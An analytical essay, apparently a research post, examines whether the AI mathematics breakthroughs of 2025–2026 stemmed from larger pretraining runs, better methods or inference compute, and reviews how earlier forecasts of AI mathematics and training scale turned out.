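The sudden fall may have happened because OpenAI fixed its pretraining. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, that public information largely explains the fall. gw calls it basically common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model codenamed Spud followed in about March 2026, close to METR's turning point. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

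After solving its problems, OpenAI could apply two years of accumulated research and use computing power it had been unable to use for pretraining. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for a few progressively larger runs, possibly overlapping. gw doesn't claim this definitely happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be better than this one and that METR should have included it.

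OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If its pretraining runs stayed the same size over that period, it could then have enlarged them by a similar factor without giving them a larger share of its chips. Li's estimates of model size, which roughly quadruple between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, also fit this account.

If gw is right, the models behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics probably came with a large increase in pretraining compute. But gw also credits two years of better methods and doesn't say how much each contributed. A company can catch up like this only once, so loss should fall more slowly after OpenAI has used its spare hardware and accumulated research.

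### Whether the measurement is misleading

Toby Ord, whose work on reinforcement learning costs raised doubts about scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI measures this loss on code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code. Doubling the share of code in the training data could lower the loss substantially without making the model better at predicting other text.

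Ivanov's results suggest that this matters little. He measured loss on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training cutoffs. Results for the three groups were strongly correlated, and his main estimate hardly changed when he used only one group. But he tested open-weight models, whose developers may have changed their data mixtures less than OpenAI did. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' loss on ordinary prose or mathematics.

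The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens:

standard error = s / √n

If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.015 for 10,000 independent tokens and about 0.005 for 100,000. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real error would be larger, but comparing models on the same text cancels much of it. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 0.141, though it could easily explain the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3. A small set is more of a problem if it contains an unusual kind of code that newer models happen to predict well.

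A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures may not correct for it. If each new token covers 10% more text, the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens, and the loss per token rises by 10%. With a loss of 0.9 per token, that could hide a real improvement of about 0.08. Progress before 2026 would then have been faster than METR's 0.022 a year, and the acceleration smaller. The new tokenizer wouldn't explain the fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

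Training choices can also shift loss without changing the finished model much. Kaplan mentions reducing the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining and adding a second training objective. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity on normal text would be infinite too. The model could still be extremely capable. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI did anything like this, and Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact.

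### How much compute the fall required

The published charts plot loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which is the chart needed to answer questions about scale. A developer can lower loss with more compute, better data or a better architecture, and all three would look the same on OpenAI's chart.

The scaling formula used earlier gives a rough idea of the compute involved. With both exponents at 0.35, the part of the loss above its minimum E falls as the 0.175th power of effective compute, so

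increase in effective compute = ((0.902 − E) / (0.761 − E))^(1/0.175)

for the fall from o3's level to GPT-6.2 Astra's. E is unknown for OpenAI's test code, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor as a difficulty. The last column of the table assumes that better methods contributed a sixfold gain, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for one year.

| Assumed minimum loss E | Increase in effective compute | Increase in training compute, if methods contributed sixfold |
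|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6-fold | None needed |
| 0.3 | 4.6-fold | None needed |
| 0.5 | 12-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.6 | 36-fold | 6-fold |

None of these cases requires a tenfold larger training run if methods gave a sixfold gain, though the last two would if methods gave no gain. The exponents come from experiments on general text and may be wrong for code, so the table mainly shows that the fall in loss is weak evidence about compute.

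It also suggests that the fall in 2026 was less unusual than the flat years before it. Effective compute usually rises about thirtyfold a year, which would be enough to produce the whole fall in a single year in the first three cases and nearly enough in the fourth. OpenAI's loss should therefore have fallen substantially between 2023 and 2025, but it hardly did. This supports gw's view that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining and then caught up.

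Anthropic's figures are clearer evidence that loss can fall without a larger model. Opus 5.5, released only a month after Fable 5.1, has a lower loss (0.243 against 0.248) and a higher AECI score (177.4 against 174.6). According to 机器之心, its base model is smaller than Fable 5.2's, so it is also smaller than Fable 5.1's if the two Fable models are the same size. In that case, Anthropic must have improved the method, trained the smaller model for longer, or both.

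In his reply to backslashN, Nesov suggests explanations for several points on Anthropic's curve. He thinks new pretraining methods helped Opus 5.5 about as much as a threefold increase in compute would have. He also thinks both companies keep pretraining the same models between releases, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, Anthropic lowered the loss from 0.250 to 0.237 and raised the AECI score by 9.5 points with more training compute but no additional parameters.

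Nesov thinks the strongest unreleased model might come from a new pretraining run that uses the better methods, rather than be a larger model designed for 2027 hardware. This is a guess, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations.

### What sped up Anthropic's progress

Anthropic's progress has also accelerated, and the dispute there is mainly about where the better methods came from. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, credited most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

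Outsiders can't fully check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version contains loss figures like OpenAI's, though he has no inside information. Anthropic has since published its loss curve, but the curve doesn't show who or what developed the methods behind it.

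The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic adopted reinforcement learning later than its competitors. A company that starts later can improve unusually fast for a while as it catches up, even if AI contributes little to its research. The published scores are compatible with this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 7.6 points over its predecessor at the same loss in February 2025, five months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. But loss doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning each later model received, so it can't settle the disagreement.

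Neither explanation requires much larger final training runs. Gains from a late start should fade as Anthropic catches up, while gains from AI-assisted research could continue or grow as the models improve. From August to November 2026, the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rose by 10.5 points, a pace of 42 points a year. A full year at that pace would easily pass the 28-point threshold for a fast jump, but the estimate is so far based on three models over three months.

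## The mathematical advances of 2025 and 2026 and what they used

Loss curves describe base models, but the advances in mathematics came from systems that each combined a trained model with the software that ran it, one or more agents and sometimes a mathematician who guided the work. The laboratories have disclosed much more about the inference they used to get these results than about the models themselves.

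### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's experimental model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold-medal cutoff. The project's three core researchers, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, explained their methods in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Their ideas had begun to come together about six months before the competition, and the final push took about two months.

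Earlier reinforcement learning had mostly rewarded answers that a program could check. Wei's technique improved the model on tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a proof in ordinary language. The team also ran several agents in parallel and let the model reason for around 100 minutes, about a thousand times as long as models had a year before. They designed these methods for general use, not for olympiads. Three former medallists graded each proof and agreed on every grade.

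More inference compute didn't help on every problem. The team used a lot of it on Problem 6, and the model eventually returned a statement that it had no answer.

OpenAI hasn't named the base model behind the gold medal. Wei thanked the colleagues who did the pretraining, but nobody in the interview mentioned a new or larger pretraining run. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time, so a better base model probably wasn't the reason for the result.

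### FrontierMath Tier 4

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compared three models at their most compute-intensive settings. GPT-5 Pro set a record by solving 6 of 48 problems, or 13%, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 5. A second run of GPT-5 Pro also solved 6, and the two runs together solved 8 different problems. All the models Epoch AI had tested had solved only 9 between them.

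Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark in June 2026 explains little of the later rise in scores. It removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected twelve, leaving 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% is 40 of 41. Even if GPT-5 Pro had failed all twelve corrected problems only because of their errors, its true score would have been at most 18 of 41, or 44%.

Extra inference explains little of the improvement either. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the easier Tiers 1–3. One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. Each doubling of runs added less than the one before, and the total seemed likely to level off below 50%. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and gave it 100 more attempts at each, but it solved none. A year later a model solved nearly all of the harder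 tier in one run, so the models themselves must have improved. The scores don't show whether pretraining or reinforcement learning improved the models.

### From one Erdős problem to ten open problems

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that. EPRINC (2026), an energy-policy research group, estimates that this took about 32 hours and roughly $1,000 of compute. The prompt stated the problem precisely and suggested no approach.

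According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems at the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. A graph is a network of points joined by edges. The conjecture is that if a graph stays connected when any one edge is removed, some collection of its cycles passes through every edge exactly twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed the announcement to the model's public release and that the prompt included an instruction not to give up.

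At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra. Nobody had made progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade. The model settled a central question in group theory by constructing a non-sofic group. It also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture and found better limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions.

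OpenAI put the cost of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. That wording implies a total for all ten problems, or about $200 each, though Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean up to $2,000 each. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates a mean cost on a similar scale, $110, for the nine AI solutions with usable data, leaving out a few very expensive ones.

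The figure covers only the search for solutions. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs. Binder estimates that formalising a result in Lean costs $940 on average, more than finding it.

Models already on sale could solve at least six of the ten problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave all ten to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Other people got both Fable and Sol to prove that non-sofic groups exist. Mowshowitz collects these attempts in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* and regrets that OpenAI didn't run Sol on the same problems with a similar budget. These results don't prove that Fable is as capable as Astra, because people already knew by then that an AI could solve these problems.

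There was some improvement between models, though. One of the five that Fable solved was a theorem about repeated quantum games. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who proved a weaker version in 2016, had given the problem to GPT-5.5 a month before the announcement, and it made little progress.

In a related result that Anthropic published on 10 August, an unreleased Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them lie on it. *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026) reports that the search used about 60 subagents and 650 early ideas failed. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product because the original request was to resolve the hypothesis.

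### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth in three dimensions. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that they don't always. A fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest account of the inference used for any of these results. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's researchers assigned groups of agents to all the open ones and to some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved one of the easier problems, the corresponding question for a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force (the Euler equations).

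The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

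The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI calls the model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and says it had been training it since 28 August, four days before the effort began. The largest pretraining runs take months, so OpenAI probably started reinforcement learning on an existing base model that day. Training continued during the search, and the researchers switched the agents to a newer version partway through. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the base model was the same as Astra's, or how large it was.

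### Local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released 706 results. Twelve days later it had a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and a Lean version a day later. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that, roughly, waves can focus very sharply only for short moments. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. It relies on an auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

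On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. OpenAI gave no figures for the model's size, its training compute or the tokens used on the proof.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version, which he had worked on with internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and would give the best possible control over how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

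In his statement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, Alpöge says that besides prompting Claude, he found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right analogue. Claude then moved far ahead of him. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI had released on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central to the proof, and notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much he used. If a line of Lean averages 15 tokens, the final text has about 250 million tokens. That is a minimum for the number generated, since it excludes the search, the failed drafts and the corrections.

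### What each advance used

| Advance | Model | New and larger base model? | Training compute | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 100 minutes of reasoning, with parallel agents; total not disclosed |
| Tier 4 at 13%, October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | No, smaller than GPT-4.5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Not disclosed |
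| Unit distance, May 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 32 hours and $1,000 |
| Ten open problems, August 2026 | Internal version of Astra | Probably new; size not disclosed | Not disclosed | About $2,000 in all |
| Zeta zeros, August 2026 | Unreleased Claude | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 31 million output tokens, about 60 subagents |
| Tier 4 at 97.6%, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Probably new; size not disclosed | Not disclosed | At most 1 million tokens per problem under Epoch AI's rules |
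| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Internal model stronger than Astra | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens |
| Local smoothing, October 2026 | OpenAI model, not named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Internal Claude models | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### How inference compares with a training run

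The published token counts allow a rough estimate of the inference compute. If Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, which was Nesov's original guess and is probably high, each output token takes 2.6 × 10¹² operations.

Spread evenly over 10,000 agents, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes come to 13 million each. Over 88 hours, that is about 41 tokens per second, a normal speed for a large model. One agent's run then took

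13 × 10⁶ × 2.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 3 million times as much. The next table applies the same assumptions to the other results. Where only a cost is known, the table uses the prices in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), $20 per million output tokens for Sol and $50 for Astra.

| Inference | Output tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
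|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten open problems, on average | 10 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/4,000,000 |
| One Navier–Stokes agent, on average | 13 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1/3,000,000 |
| Unit distance | 20–50 million | 0.5–1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1/1,900,000 to 1/770,000 |
| Zeta zeros | 31 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1/1,200,000 |
| Final text of the Riemann proof | 250 million | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1/150,000 |
| Euler equations, at the same speed per agent | 740 million | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1/50,000 |
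| Navier–Stokes, all agents | 130 billion | 3.4 × 10²³ | 1/300 |
| All problems in that effort | 300 billion | 7.8 × 10²³ | 1/130 |

These figures leave out the compute for reading prompts and handling long texts. Binder estimates 6.5 × 10²³ operations for the Navier–Stokes proof, almost twice the figure in the table. Even if the table's figure were ten times too low, the proof would have used only about 3% as much compute as a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

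The dollar figures are consistent with this. 130 billion output tokens would cost $2.6 million at Sol's price and $6.5 million at Astra's, and Willison estimates that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's price. Renting the chips might have cost less, about $1.9 million for 3.4 × 10²³ operations at $2 per H100-hour and 10% utilisation. The run would have occupied about 11,000 H100s for 88 hours, less than 1% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

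The Navier–Stokes result therefore took about 13,000 times as many inference tokens as the average of the ten August problems. Even the largest of these token counts gives almost no information about the size of the model's training run.

### Whether this was a fast jump

Whether 2026 counts as a fast jump, at least double the earlier pace, depends on the measure.

Astra set a record on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but scores on that index rose too slowly to count as a fast jump (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

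Tier 4 is closer to the threshold. On the S-shaped curve behind the index, steady growth in ability multiplies the odds of solving a problem by the same factor each month. The odds on Tier 4 rose 2.7-fold in three months, from about 1 to 19 in July 2025 to 1 to 7 in October. By September 2026 they had risen a further 280-fold, to 40 to 1. That rise took 11 months and would have taken 17 at the earlier pace, so progress was about one and a half times as fast. However, the estimate of the earlier pace rests on a difference of three or four problems.

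The largest change by far was in the number of open problems solved. Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematics papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved between late May and the start of December 2026, more than from 1992 through 2025. Before that, about one was solved in a typical year, and the most in any year was four. Mathematicians had not neglected such problems, which took up most of their effort over those decades.

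By this last measure, 2026 was a fast jump in what AI could contribute to research mathematics. But the count exaggerates the growth in ability, because people also put more effort into using the models. In 2025 few people gave a model thousands of dollars' worth of tokens to work on a famous conjecture, and by October 2026 OpenAI could release 706 results in a day. The attempts with Fable and Sol suggest that existing models could already solve some open problems that nobody had asked them to solve.

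A steady rise in ability can also produce a sudden rise in the number of theorems proved, because a single wrong step makes a long proof fail. The index and the count of solved problems may therefore measure the same progress.

### Which steps came with new base models

The advances of 2025 came without any sign of a larger base model, and GPT-5 Pro mainly added inference to GPT-5.

In 2026 the advances coincided with better base models. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall early in the year, before the unit distance result, and Pachocki says groundbreaking mathematics began when the loss reached about 0.76. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) reports that OpenAI pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas.

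That report allows a rough estimate of Astra's pretraining compute. If 100,000 GPUs ran for 90 days at 15–35% utilisation, they performed 1.2 to 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations with H100s, or 2.9 to 6.7 × 10²⁶ with GB200s. GB200s are newer and about two and a half times as fast. Epoch AI's comparison with Grok 4 implies about 10²⁶ operations for GPT-5. On these estimates, Astra's run was one to seven times as large as GPT-5's, short of the tenfold threshold. But "more than 100,000" sets no upper limit, and 150,000 GB200s running for 90 days at 35% utilisation would reach the threshold of 10²⁷.

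Astra's price per token is 2.5 times Sol's, which could mean a larger model, a higher margin or both. Despite the price difference, Artificial Analysis gave the two models the same score on its Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability.

Anthropic's advances also came from models with falling loss, but the company hasn't disclosed the training compute of the internal models behind the Riemann proof.

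The timing of the 2026 advances is weak evidence that new base models caused them. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within a few months, so almost any result that year would have come soon after a new model. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees o3 and Sol as the step changes in autonomous mathematics and doubts that Astra was one. o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so if Glazer is right, at least one of the two step changes did not require a better base model.

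### Unreported failures and mixed causes

Laboratories choose which results to announce. Brown confirmed that OpenAI had tried and failed to solve other major problems with Astra, but OpenAI didn't say how many. Suppose it had spent $200 on each of 200 problems and solved ten. The ten successful attempts would still have cost $2,000, but all 200 would have cost $40,000, or $4,000 per solution, and the success rate would have been 5%.

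OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes is unusual because it includes the other attempts, which used 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens and left the other Millennium problems unsolved. OpenAI also concentrated its agents on the problem that looked most promising, so the successful attempt was not typical.

The problems that AI has solved may also differ from the rest. A famous problem can be open because it is very hard, or because few people with the right combination of skills have tried it. A list of solved problems contains more of the second kind, so we can't use it to tell how well a model would do on a random sample of open problems.

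Even a complete list of attempts wouldn't show how much each factor contributed to a success. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the model, the number of agents, the hints and the version in use all changed within a week. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge combined his own ideas with a result from OpenAI, stronger internal models and an unknown amount of inference. To find out what the newest model contributed, someone would have to repeat the work with an older model and the same agents, hints and budget. Alpöge's test of Fable on the ten August problems comes closest to this, and it suggests that about half of them didn't need Astra.

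Tests with problems chosen in advance avoid this selection. In February 2026, OpenAI solved five of the ten problems in the First Proof test within a week. Experts reviewed the answers and asked the model to expand some, and Pachocki said the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a stricter test from Epoch AI, with 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, each formalised in Lean. A system must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. Every failure counts, and models of different sizes get the same problems and budget.

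## How earlier forecasts of mathematics and scale turned out

Forecasts, like problems chosen in advance, have the advantage that nobody can adjust them once the answer is known. If jumps in AI mathematics depend on unforeseen increases in scale, training runs should have been larger than forecast whenever mathematical progress was faster than forecast. Better methods are the likelier explanation if progress was faster than forecast while training runs stayed close to their predicted size.

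### The MATH contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had created the MATH benchmark, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would have on MATH on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The record was then 6.9%. The forecasters' central prediction was 12.7% for 2022 and 52% for 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress.

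The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, almost as high as the forecast for 2025, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting track record, to forecast the score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google released on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, the forecasters would have been too optimistic.

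The contest included two questions about how much compute countries and organisations would use, but Steinhardt left them out of his review. The usual trend of fivefold growth a year can stand in for a forecast. PaLM, the model underneath Minerva, used eight times the training compute of GPT-3 and came out almost two years later, which is growth of about threefold a year. PaLM on its own scored 8.8% on MATH, below the 12.7% that forecasters expected from all sources of progress together. Google's extra mathematical training and majority voting took Minerva's score above the forecast.

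The contest's forecast for MMLU failed in a similar way. Forecasters expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Chinchilla had come close to that result with no more compute than Gopher.

Steinhardt then published his own forecast for June 2023, which he reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). He expected a larger and better-trained model to add about 6 percentage points. A version of GPT-4, which had about eight times PaLM's training compute, raised the record by 19 points to 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast. He attributes the rest of the gain mainly to OpenAI fine-tuning the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. Forecasting thus went well in the year when the base model's training compute grew about eightfold, after failing badly in the year when the base model grew slowly.

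### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI progress is gradual or comes in sudden jumps. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, first gave it less than 4%. He then went through ten past olympiads, judged that a very impressive theorem prover could plausibly win gold at two of them and that four more were "tough but possible", and raised his forecast to 8%. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time was about 8% by 2025, with a median date of 2039.

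Under the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI that existed before the contest won gold within the time limits at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally Problem 6. After the gold medals of July 2025, a prediction market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano agreed with the resolution. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved Problem 6.

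Yudkowsky noted that theorem-proving models of the day had about 700 million parameters, and asked whether Christiano would find a gold medal unsurprising if someone built a model with 70 billion. Christiano replied that spending could rise by a few orders of magnitude and many easy improvements remained, but that he still didn't expect this to be enough. Yudkowsky suspected that the field was waiting for a new algorithm, "not just a bigger investment". He compared this to AlphaGo, the Go program that became possible when DeepMind combined neural networks with tree search.

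Christiano had therefore already allowed for much larger models when he gave his 8% forecast. He was also closer to the truth about the scale of training runs, though he was badly wrong about the mathematics. In 2021 he expected "truly massive training runs", but thought growth would slow down. In 2022 he said he considered a $1 billion run much more likely than Yudkowsky did. Grok 4, which probably cost $0.8–1.9 billion at rental prices, came out in the same month as the gold medals.

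Christiano said in advance that he would take losing the bet as significant evidence that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than steady scaling does. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt transition to powerful AI, would rise from 30% to 50%. But he said the bet was a poor test of trend extrapolation, because so few people had worked on theorem proving that there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

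Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favours his view by only a factor of two. The medal also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about mathematics and scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) and 89 experts on various risks. Teams discussed their forecasts in writing and could revise them.

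Forecasters were far too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a mathematical olympiad gold medal by July 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the score that AI eventually reached on the MATH benchmark, and AI experts gave it 21.4%.

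In question 46, the tournament's forecasters predicted the compute bill of the most expensive AI experiment up to three dates, the ends of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the medians for 2024 as $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts from all fields. GPT-4 had already cost over $100 million by March 2023. Epoch AI estimates a lower cost, about $50 million, which is above the superforecasters' median but below the experts'.

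Some teams expected so little because they thought costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years and technology companies were cutting budgets. One team reasoned from Chinchilla that developers lacked the data to train models much larger than 100 billion parameters, and predicted that GPT-4 would not be significantly larger than Chinchilla. By the usual estimates, GPT-4 had about 25 times as many total parameters as Chinchilla and used 34 times the training compute. None of the written arguments that Hadshar quotes connects spending with mathematics.

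Ajeya Cotra's forecast was much closer. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, she forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, though in 2022 she thought it a little less likely. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the two sets of forecasts, including how many operations a dollar would buy. Multiplying operations per dollar by spending gives a rough forecast of training compute.

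| Forecast | For | Spending | Operations per dollar | Implied compute (FLOP) | Largest run with a public figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | About 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Cotra, with her 2022 prices | 2025 | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | About 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | End of 2024 | $35 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) |
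| Superforecasters, 2022 | End of 2030 | $100 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 passed this in 2025 |

The $100 million figure for 2030 comes from a comment on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023), which also gives $250 million as the 95th percentile. The 2030 figure is based on superforecasters' expectation that the cost of compute would halve every 4.1 years.

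The superforecasters' forecast for the largest training run at the end of 2024, measured in operations, was only about a third too low. Their larger mistake was to expect slow growth afterwards. If the largest run had grown steadily between their figures for 2024 and 2030, it would have used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2025. Grok 4 used about 17 times as much.

The tournament therefore fits better than Steinhardt's contest with the view that jumps in AI mathematics need more scale than forecasters expected. People who expected no training run as large as Grok 4's until after 2030 had some reason to doubt that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025.

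But Grok 4 did not win the medal. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of its olympiad model. If it was similar to GPT-5's, at about 10²⁶ FLOP, it was three to four times what the superforecasters had forecast, or about nine months of growth at the trend of fivefold a year. That error seems too small to explain odds as low as 2.3%.

The superforecasters probably also underestimated how fast training methods would improve. They were asked how much less compute would be needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard, and their answers implied that efficiency would improve 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year. Most estimates for language models are between threefold and tenfold a year, although the tasks differ enough to make this a loose comparison. Since the superforecasters underestimated spending and probably methods too, it is hard to tell which error led them to underestimate progress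 in mathematics.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

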